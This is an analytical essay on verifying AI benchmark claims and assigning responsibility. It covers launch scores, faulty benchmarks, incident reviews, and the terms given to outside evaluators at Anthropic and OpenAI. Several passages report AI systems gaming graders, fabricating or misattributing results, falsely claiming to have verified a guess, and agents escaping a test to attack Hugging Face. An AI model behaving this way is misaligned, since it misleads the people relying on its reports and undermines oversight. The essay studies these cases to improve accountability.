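For seven months, outsiders mostly had to rely on Appen and the company. In June, tens of thousands of people were on the waiting list and only a handful had access. Then, on 2 December 2026, Subquadratic opened a new model, Savant, to the public. Savant takes 4 million tokens, not 12 million. Alex Whedon, the co-founder who now runs the company, said he wanted customers to get used to 4 million first (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*).

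According to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), Savant scores 92.6% on the 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks at its full context length. Checking this would be cheap. Subquadratic lists a price of 10 cents per million input tokens, so a question with 4 million tokens of text costs about 40 cents. Running 100 questions on each task, as Appen did at the shorter length, would cost about $520, plus a small charge for the answers.

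An outsider can check part of the efficiency claim by timing the model's responses. Subquadratic says that Savant begins its answer after 10.28 seconds when given 1 million tokens and after 45 seconds when given 4 million. That is 4.4 times as long for 4 times the text, whereas with dense attention the ratio would be closer to 16. The test isn't perfect, since a company could reduce the delay by assigning more chips to longer requests.

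Savant also uses a newer version of the attention method. Subquadratic says this version saves 23 times the computing at 128,000 tokens, where Appen measured 7.9 times for the old one, so Appen's figures can't be assumed to apply to Savant. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) reports an outside test of another Subquadratic model. Snap came first in an index of decision-making tests, one point ahead of two competitors. Artificial Analysis also noted that Snap's accuracy on one hard set of questions had fallen from 9% to 2%, a kind of detail launch posts tend to omit. But Snap accepts only 384,000 tokens, so its score is weak evidence of performance at 4 million tokens and even weaker evidence at 12 million.

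The speed claim for the older attention method is now well supported. A Subquadratic model can probably also find one fact in 12 million tokens. There is no public test of whether it can reason over 12 million tokens as well as a leading model reasons over a short text, so that question remains open. The lack of a test is a reason to withhold belief, but not evidence that the company lied.

### What the developer owes

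The more surprising a result is, the more evidence a developer should have before publishing it. Advertising law has a similar rule. Shumer announced scores that another man had given him, and neither had tried to run the model as an outside user would. An afternoon of testing a freshly downloaded copy might have exposed the problem. If better evidence is too expensive, the developer can make a weaker claim, such as that it ran the test once and nobody has repeated it.

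The developer should also let independent testers choose the questions, know which version is answering, and publish a bad result. A test the company commissions can still be useful, as Appen's timing tests were, because the testers saw the code and described what they did. However, Subquadratic could have let several outside groups try the 12-million-token version in May without opening it to everyone.

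The developer should say in advance what would refute the claim. Shumer could have written that he would withdraw his claim if the model scored below 85% on MMLU when other people downloaded and tested it. Instead, when the public version failed, discussion turned to problems with the upload and then to a private version. Each explanation could have been true, but a claim can't be tested if every failure is met with a new explanation. A good statement from Subquadratic would give the lowest acceptable accuracy at 12 million tokens on tasks that require many facts, and the largest acceptable increase in response time.

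When a result meets the stated condition for refutation, the developer should promptly withdraw the claim, even if it still believes it. Shumer could have marked the scores as unconfirmed on 7 September, while he looked into the upload. People like Jin, who was spending time and computing power on the model, would then have known how much confidence the scores deserved, and Shumer would not have had to concede fraud or even error.

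### Secrets and true surprises

Developers will object that this access would expose trade secrets, but that is a weak reason to refuse outside tests. Testers can send questions through an API without seeing the code or the model, and a few can inspect the code in confidence, as Appen did. The concern does justify not publishing the code or the model, since a company like Subquadratic has little to sell except its method, and a competitor that learned how it worked could copy it.

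Cryptography can help establish which model is answering. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a tool that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a reply came from a particular model the company committed to in advance, without revealing the model itself. The tool handled a 400-billion-parameter model at 110 tokens per second on one chip. At that speed, 198 answers of 10,000 tokens each would take about five hours. If the tool had existed in 2024, Glaive could have used it to answer the suspicion about Claude, but not to show whether the model had seen the test questions in training.

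A more serious worry is that strict demands would suppress results that are surprising but true. Many AI results of 2026, such as the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, would have looked implausible a year earlier, so a reader who dismissed every such claim would have been wrong repeatedly.

David Harvey, a mathematician at UNSW Sydney, assessed one of these claims in October. An AI company had released a paper with a method for multiplying two n-digit binary numbers in fewer than about n log n steps, for large enough n. Harvey and a colleague had reached n log n in 2021, and experts widely believed that nobody could do better. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), Harvey calls the new bound "utterly ridiculous" but then concludes that it is plausible.

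His reasons were that the company had a record of serious work, nobody had reported an error in two weeks, and he had come to understand parts of the argument by questioning Claude Fable 5.1 about it. He set a good example for sceptics by admitting that he had not checked the proof in detail and by naming the evidence that would greatly increase his confidence, a computer-checked proof whose definitions and main statement an expert had reviewed.

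The mathematical successes should make people slower to dismiss AI companies, but they don't justify the same trust in a benchmark score. A correctly stated theorem almost never passes a computer check if it is false, so passing can quickly make even a very unlikely claim believable, but a poor benchmark test can let a false claim through quite easily.

The duty also needn't stop developers from announcing surprising results. In the Larch example, the strict test rejects one true claim in ten, the same as the company's own test, but lets through about 10 false claims instead of 198. A developer whose true claim fails can still publish it as unconfirmed and try again. The main drawback is delay, which can hurt a start-up that needs customers or investors soon. Such a start-up can still announce early if it says plainly which parts of the claim nobody outside the company has checked.

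Critics have duties too. Cuth wrote in May that the evidence didn't show a "Theranos-style fraud", and that a technical paper, an open API or a public reproduction could change the verdict. Subquadratic has since published a technical report and opened an API. Anyone who still calls the company a fraud should have to point to a test its models have failed.

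## Who is responsible when many people, outside firms and AI systems produced the number?

No one at a large company knows everything the company knows, although it is convenient to speak of "the developer" as if it were one person who did. OpenAI's research teams calculate their own scores and pass them to a central team for publication. Even a small project can divide the work, as when Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B with scores that Sahil Chaudhary had given him. The person who made a mistake, the person who could have caught it and the person who published it may all be different, and they may work for different organisations.

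### Who knows and who decides

The table shows a typical chain of roles behind a launch score. Companies divide the work differently, and in a start-up one person may fill several roles.

| Role | What they can know | What they control | What they often cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data team | What went into the training data | Sources and filters | Which scores the company will publish |
| Evaluation team | The harness, the number of runs and the model's answers | How the test runs and which oddities to investigate | The full training data; the final launch page |
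| Research lead | Warnings from both teams | Which checkpoint and which score to put forward | Individual answers, unless someone points them out |
| Communications staff | What readers will see | Labels, footnotes and headlines | Whether the test was valid |
| Executives | The commercial stakes | The deadline, the budget and any delay | Most of the technical detail |
| Benchmark maker | The questions and the answer key | Corrections and new versions | The model's training data |
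| Outside evaluator | Its own runs | Its method and what it publishes | The company's other runs; sometimes which model is answering |

Executives have the most control over the launch but usually know the least about the test, while outside evaluators understand the test but have little control over the launch. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score at only one effort setting because the testing window was short. Even a careful evaluator can't apply its method fully if it gets access just before the launch. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, outside testers of Claude Fable 5 couldn't readily tell which model they were getting.

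A single chart can depend on many of these people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the July 2026 launch page, charts results on the coding benchmark Frontier-Bench at different effort settings. Anthropic claims that Opus 5 beats all other models and more than doubles the performance of the older Opus 4.8. According to a footnote, Anthropic ran the test itself and averaged five attempts per task. When safety filters blocked Opus 5 or Fable 5, Opus 4.8 took over.

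The chart is open to the same criticism as Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score, which also included another model's answers, and the footnote doesn't give the share of answers that came from the other model. Suppose Opus 5 could solve 60% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 could solve 25%, and the filters blocked Opus 5 on a representative tenth of them. The chart would show 56.5%, but Opus 5 alone would score 54% with blocked tasks counted as failures. The substitution can't explain Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8, because including Opus 4.8's answers brings the two scores closer. It matters more for a close comparison with another company's model. Whoever designed the filters, whoever chose the fallback for the test and whoever put the explanation in a footnote all affected what readers took from the chart.

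### How small choices add up

Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. A group causes harm that no member intended, and no member knew or did enough to seem responsible for all of it.

Suppose a rival's model averages 72% on a coding benchmark, and a company's new model would average 70% under the same conditions. The company's data team leaves some near-copies of the test questions in the training data, expecting the evaluation team to screen for them, and this adds 1.5 points. The evaluation team runs the test five times and passes on all five scores with the best at the top, which adds 1.7 points. The research lead approves a harness that suits the model better than the one the rival used, which adds another 2. Communications staff round 75.2% to 75% and cut the note about the harness to save space. The company now claims a 3-point lead over a model that scores 2 points higher than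 its own under the same conditions.

Each contribution is smaller than the margin of error on many benchmarks. The evaluation team knew about the five runs but hadn't seen the launch page, while the communications staff knew what readers would see but didn't know there had been five runs. An investigator would find nobody who knowingly misled readers, even though the company's employees together had all the facts. A company could also divide its work this way on purpose, so that nobody has to know the whole story.

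### The firm, a signature or a share for everyone

One answer is to hold the company as a whole responsible for whatever it publishes. It set the deadline and benefits from the score, and a customer shouldn't have to work out who reports to whom before asking for a correction. The company also can't excuse itself by pointing out that its knowledge was spread across several departments.

A penalty on the company may not reach anyone who could have prevented the error. It may fall on shareholders, or on staff who had nothing to do with the score, as apparently happened when Meta sidelined its whole generative AI organisation after Llama 4. A rich company can also treat penalties as a business expense. If a falsely claimed lead brings in $50 million and there is a one-in-five chance of a $100 million penalty, the expected penalty is only $20 million.

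A second answer is to have a named person sign for the results. Before the launch, the signer would confirm in writing which checkpoint produced each score, how many runs the team made, which harness it used to test each rival model and which warnings remain unresolved. Chief executives of listed American companies already certify financial reports. The main benefit is that, before anything goes wrong, someone has to collect facts that would otherwise stay in separate departments.

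The signer couldn't re-run forty benchmarks, but could trace a sample of scores back to the logs. If four of the forty scores in a table are wrong, tracing ten chosen at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of them.

The company might get a junior evaluation engineer to sign, even though that engineer can't delay a launch the chief executive has already announced and may never see the final page. If the scores turn out to be wrong, the company can dismiss the engineer, say it has dealt with the matter and keep the same deadlines. Version history makes this easier because it shows who changed the grader but not which manager set the deadline.

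A signature should therefore count only if the signer can open every log and hold back a score without asking permission. In most companies that means a senior research lead or an executive. Giving the job to someone without those powers should count against the company. Senior people may sign without reading, so the signer should also record which scores they traced to the logs.

In principle, it is fairest to divide responsibility according to what each party controlled. The data team would answer for the leaked questions and the communications staff for the missing note. People outside the company, such as the benchmark maker, can also be held responsible this way. This approach protects junior staff better than relying on a signature, because someone who couldn't have changed the outcome bears little of the blame.

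But the shares of responsibility may add up to less than the whole. In the example, nobody added more than 2 points, so an inquiry might find each contribution too small to be negligent, and then nobody would answer for the 5-point error. Control can also overlap. The research lead could have asked about the training data and the number of runs as well as the harness, so it's unclear how much of the other teams' share belongs to the lead.

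The best arrangement uses all three. The company should owe the correction and any compensation in full, even if nobody has established who did what. The signer should answer for whether the checks took place. Dividing responsibility by how much control each party had can guide discipline inside the company and claims between companies. An employee who reported the problem in writing should bear little or no blame, and whoever ignored the report should bear more.

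### When the benchmark itself is wrong

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them private, that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI. On 11 May 2026, Epoch warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a new version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

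On Tier 4, the hardest part, GPT-5.5's score rose from about 35% to 73%. If two Tier 4 problems were public before the audit, as they are now, the private test shrank from 48 problems to 41, and GPT-5.5's correct answers rose from about 17 to about 30. Removing the seven bad problems alone could have raised its score only to about 41%. Most of the rise must have come from the 12 corrected problems, unless the new run was lucky or used better settings. The old version probably marked many of the model's correct answers as wrong.

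The errors also hid differences between models. Nineteen of the original 50 Tier 4 problems had errors. If each of those errors caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. Strong models lost more points than weak ones, because a weak model would have missed most of those problems anyway.

A developer that published an old FrontierMath score in good faith did nothing wrong, because it couldn't see most of the problems and had good reason to trust a test that experts had vetted. OpenAI, which helped fund the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of it, had a better chance of noticing errors in the part it could see. Epoch AI is mainly responsible because it chose the vetting process and held the answer key.

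The developer's duties begin when it learns of the fault. From 11 May, anyone quoting a FrontierMath score should have mentioned the warning, and from 12 June they should have used the corrected score or marked the old one as out of date. They should also never compare a corrected score with an old one. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, about 25 points above GPT-5.5's corrected score and about 63 points above its old one. A chart comparing Astra's score with GPT-5.5's old one would make OpenAI's progress look two and a half times as large, even though both numbers came from real tests.

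None of this calls for a penalty or for compensation from the developer, but a developer may have to reconsider decisions it based on the faulty score. This would be urgent if the same kind of error affected a test of dangerous abilities, where an answer key that rejects correct answers makes a model look safer than it is. The developer would have to re-run the test and check whether the model's safeguards were still strong enough, whoever had made the mistake.

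Epoch AI handled the correction well in several respects. It warned readers a month before it had new scores, listed how many problems it had changed in each part and kept the old version available. It's harder to say whether the original errors were negligent. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so a full second check by people would have been expensive. AI systems can now do much of that checking, so a benchmark maker that doesn't use them will have a weaker excuse for such errors.

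### When an AI system makes the mistake

A model can itself make a score false, as IQuest-Coder did by looking up fixes in version histories during a test. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test works. In the center's own records, they found models that had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task properly. The center counted successes due to cheating in 4.8% of the records for one internal security benchmark and in well under 1% for two other benchmarks. These figures are from 2025 and are minimums. The benchmark maker can close such gaps and the evaluation team can read the records, so both may share responsibility for a score the model got by cheating.

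AI agents also run experiments and write up the results. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to American national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and specified what a successful one would need. Nine AI agents attempted all 15, with access to the original papers, code and data, and with no time limit. They received the rules in advance, including a requirement that every number match an entry in their logs. GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission four times against a list of specific questions.

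Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. The paper didn't match the code in 90 cases, reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and the agent claimed work it hadn't completed in 68. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

The researchers also read the working records of 64 submissions and found that in 58 of them the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then built a completion checker from the same schedule. The checker reported all 41 runs complete. Human teams make this mistake too when the person who wrote a faulty procedure also writes the test for it.

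A paper failed if it broke a single integrity rule, so the 114 failures don't mean that most of the results were invented. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 20% of the individual checks had failed, and that hard-coded results, a sign of deliberate cheating, were very rare. The number of failures also depends on the judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 re-graded 30 of the papers, it passed 12, twice as many as Astra. Astra had also passed 11 of its own 15 papers, but favouritism is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Claude also found OpenAI's agents the most reliable. The scientists agreed with Astra on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its research goal, which is a separate question from whether the paper was honest.

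Alfaqeeh and colleagues then had human annotators trace where individual numbers came from. The annotators checked 256 numbers from 18 papers, 211 of which were actual results, and found that 53 lacked proper support. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. For example, some agents had reported a standard deviation as an average, or the result of one run as the average of several. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that most of the unsupported numbers were misattributed, not fabricated. They argue that misattribution calls for better records rather than the detection and sanction that fabrication requires.

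This conclusion may be too generous to the agents. Their files contained so many numbers that almost any value would match one of them. When the researchers altered reported values slightly so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched something in the files. An invented number would usually have looked misattributed too, so the figure of 47 out of 53 (89%) is weak evidence that the errors were mix-ups rather than inventions. The recurring patterns do suggest that many of them were real mix-ups. But one agent credited its new method with a result that belonged to the baseline it was trying to improve on, and a person who did that knowingly would be falsifying results.

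The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a similar problem inside Anthropic. A researcher asked Claude to verify which model had produced a dataset. Claude gave the task to a second agent, which couldn't confirm the answer but guessed Opus 4.7. Claude reported the guess as fact and added, "I verified this myself." The researcher later learned from the colleague who had made the dataset that the model was Haiku 4.5. Anthropic wrote that the failures it had seen in such cases "would not be tolerated among Anthropic staff". If a guess like this reached a launch table, a score could appear under the wrong model's name even though every person involved had acted in good faith.

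### Does delegation lower the duty to check?

A developer could argue that it shouldn't have to repeat an AI agent's work to check it. People rely on calculators without redoing the sums, and if an agent makes fewer mistakes than an employee, it seems odd to check the agent more. Delegating the work would also have little point if someone had to do it all again.

A lower error rate isn't enough, though, if the agent produces far more results. A human team that reports 50 numbers and gets 4% wrong leaves the company with two wrong numbers, while an agent that reports 1,000 and gets 1% wrong leaves it with ten. The agent's errors may also be harder to spot, because it can repeat the same faulty assumption in every test it runs, so that no single result looks odd.

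Delegating work to an AI agent also removes an ordinary safeguard. An employee can refuse to sign off a false result, and risks their career by signing. Threatening an AI agent's reputation can't deter it, and it can't compensate a customer. The people who gave it the work and accepted the result therefore have to take its share of the responsibility.

The developer also knows about the risk, because the studies by Lee and Alfaqeeh are public and Anthropic itself published the dataset case. A company that puts an agent's unchecked numbers in a launch table can therefore foresee that one might be misattributed.

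A developer that delegates work to an AI agent therefore has a greater duty to check it, at least for now. Developers can check less as agents improve, and Astra passed 11 out of 15, while six other agents in the study passed none. But a developer should first measure how often its own agent is wrong on the kind of work it is delegating.

A simple program can do some of the checking. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built one that looks for a reported number in the agent's files and tests whether the surrounding words identify the same result. It certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were properly supported. Claude Opus 5.5, working as a checker, recognised far more of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods worked best together. Of 129 numbers not used to tune any of the methods, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were right.

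A person must check the numbers the program couldn't certify. Most of these turned out to be fine, so a failed automatic check is not an accusation. The reviewer needs enough time, since checking 1,000 numbers at five minutes each would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks. An executive who gives a junior employee one afternoon for that review has made it impossible and should answer for the errors that get through.

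## How do commercial incentives affect the review of an incident?

An executive who allows one afternoon for a check that needs two weeks probably has a launch date to meet. High scores attract customers, engineers and investors, and Forlini notes in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic are heading towards selling shares to the public. Checking delays those rewards and may turn up something embarrassing.

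Commercial pressure continues after the launch, when the company has to decide whether to hold an incident review, an inquiry into how a misreported result or other failure happened and who was responsible. The company holds the records and has the most to lose from a harsh finding. It can influence the outcome without forging anything, by deciding not to open a review, choosing friendly investigators, limiting what they see, paying for their work, editing their report or delaying its publication.

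### What companies choose to advertise

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied which benchmarks 11 major developers highlighted when they launched models in 2025. They chose the developers based on their performance on LMArena and their place in Stanford's AI Index. They recorded by hand every benchmark in the main announcement for each of 139 releases. They left out technical documents such as system cards because they wanted to know what companies advertise to the general public.

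Of the 139 releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, for a total of 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each highlighted by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores.

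With so many benchmarks to choose from, almost any developer can look good. Suppose two models are equally good, and each has an even chance of coming out ahead on each of 20 unrelated benchmarks. Either model has a 99.4% chance of leading on at least five, so its developer can nearly always publish a chart showing five wins. A reviewer who checked only the numbers in that chart would find them all correct, so a review also has to cover the results the developer left out.

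The study doesn't prove that developers choose benchmarks this way. Some of the releases were image, audio or video models, which need their own tests, the researchers couldn't see scores that companies kept private, and the data covers only one year. But Baack and colleagues have good grounds to conclude that benchmarks now serve as marketing tools as well as scientific ones.

Developers kept citing a benchmark in their launches after its faults were known. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the launches that mentioned the test came after that report, though later mentions would have outnumbered earlier ones anyway because developers tend to adopt a new benchmark gradually.

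None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias, harm or safety. Developers usually report such tests in system cards, which fewer people read.

### Whether anyone opens a review

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had misused a German wiki page. OpenAI confirmed that it had known about what it called the "wiki incident" and had not reported it, according to Forlini. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid bad publicity, or it may have thought the incident too minor to report, but the admission doesn't establish the reason. No benchmark score was at stake, but a company that discovers a wrong score also has to choose whether to report it.

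Whether a company reviews a doubtful score can depend on which choice it expects to cost less. Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its headline score is wrong. A proper review would delay the launch and cost $10 million in sales. If outsiders expose a wrong score, the company loses $100 million, but they catch only a quarter of such errors. Skipping the review would then cost $5 million on average, so the company makes more money by launching on time. If outsiders caught 60% of errors, skipping the review would cost $12 million on average, and the company would do better to wait.

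METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wants companies to have less discretion over serious incidents. It has documented 44 cases in which large companies' AI agents faked results, escaped from tests or did things their users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

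### Who investigates, and what they see

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI allowed outsiders to investigate, within limits. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood, a research group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July. METR (2026) disclosed that the scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

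This last exclusion matters most for accountability, because the investigators could describe what the agents did, but it was not their job to judge whether OpenAI had looked into the incident properly. Someone reviewing a false benchmark score could similarly study the model's answers for weeks without learning who had approved the score.

METR had much more time at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. That is at least 27 weeks of one person's work, compared with less than four for three people working six days. The two assignments were very different,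 but investigators with more time are more likely to find something nobody mentioned to them.

The choice of investigator can also distort a review, even when the investigator is competent. A company that can pick its own tester, as Subquadratic picked Appen, is unlikely to pick its harshest critic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

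METR's record is some evidence that commercial incentives don't always stop reviewers from criticizing a company. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had misreported a small result by counting a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model.

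METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) follows the same pattern. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that Anthropic controlled would be unlikely to publish these criticisms. Still, METR accepted the main conclusion both times, and outsiders can't tell whether friendly ties to Anthropic made that easier.

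### Who pays

FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, shows how funding can damage trust in a result. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored under 2%. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that its contract barred Epoch AI, which runs it, from disclosing this until the day of the o3 announcement. A contractor for Epoch AI publicly complained that mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

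Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch AI had held back a separate set of problems to check scores. The AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". When Meyer's article appeared, OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about whether it had used its access in training.

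Late disclosure doesn't prove that o3 had trained on the problems. The separate set could provide only rough evidence of whether it had. If Epoch AI had kept back 50 problems and OpenAI had seen 250, a model scoring about 25% would have to do about 13 percentage points better on the problems OpenAI had seen for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Disclosing the funding from the start would have been much simpler, and would have let readers decide how far to trust the score.

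METR tries to avoid financial conflicts of interest by relying on donations and, as standard policy, refusing payment from the companies it assesses. It does accept free use of their models. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits to run experiments and warned that this could weaken the investigation, according to Perrigo (2026) in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*.

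Investigators who receive OpenAI credits are right to warn readers about them. The credits are less of a temptation than a fee because they can't be used to pay salaries, but investigators who need them have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. If investigators use OpenAI's models to analyse the behaviour of other OpenAI models, the two sets of models may also have the same blind spots.

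OpenAI says it wants outside scrutiny. In November its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that outside opinions on safety work would be "increasingly important and valuable", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also didn't prevent the investigators from disclosing the credits.

A shared fund could remove most of the dependence. If four large developers each contributed $1 million a year, the fund could pay for the computing for ten inquiries of this size, and the investigators could choose whose models to use.

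### Who edits the report, and when it appears

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. The report opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers." This is a legitimate reason, and possibly a good one for public safety too, but the redactions would hide a weak argument equally well. METR partly made up for this by listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

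Companies don't always redact that much. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the four redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except in cases the report notes.

A company can also remove doubts from its own report before publishing it. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97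 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate, so it was not a false report. But it expressed more certainty than Anthropic had, and outsiders learned this only because METR had read both versions. To guard against undisclosed edits to its own work, METR published its May review in two versions, the original and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original.

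The timing of publication matters because many people see only the first version of a story, as with the Astra scores that changed within hours of launch. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published its 37-page account of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August 2026, the same day that METR and Redwood published their 91-page analysis. Journalists could therefore compare the two immediately. If OpenAI had published a week earlier, its account would have dominated the coverage, and fewer people would have seen any disagreement from METR and Redwood.

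### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

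| Term | METR at Anthropic | Outside assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company equipment, office space and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Staff and time | Six METR employees | Six people for four months from Apollo Research; a six-week pilot by Transluce |
| Veto | None | No general veto, but Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
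| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and other confidential information |
| Delay | Anthropic can't block a report | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Publication | METR publishes its own reports and can say whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Assessors publish their own reports and can explain how redactions affected their conclusions |

Anthropic's terms are better for METR on nearly every point. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the equipment and workspace. Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can redact material including customer data, legally privileged material and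 details of model architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited publication rights.

It is too early to know how much the narrow categories will help. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November study, which is much broader than the terms it announced in October. METR had begun the study in August, so the old terms may have carried over. If Anthropic redacts as much from the next report, the narrow categories will have made little difference.

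OpenAI's terms for Transluce's review fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from a stronger commitment. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

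Transluce negotiated some useful protections. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so at least one body above the company's managers will see all the findings.

One restriction in the terms for Apollo Research, another safety research group, could seriously weaken an incident review. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee's account of a warning that a manager ignored may be the only evidence of recklessness, and OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could still disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.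 It could also object if OpenAI tried to redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

On 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, it announced a pilot with more limited access in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may reasonably have thought that limited access was better than none. But OpenAI could always have chosen another evaluator, which puts any evaluator in a weak position to negotiate.

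Both arrangements focus mainly on safety, so an outsider at OpenAI may learn a lot about how the company tests for deception without checking any of the coding scores it publishes when it launches a model.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for the plants

Environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar problem. Industrial plants had to submit pollution audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a randomised trial published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants over two years.

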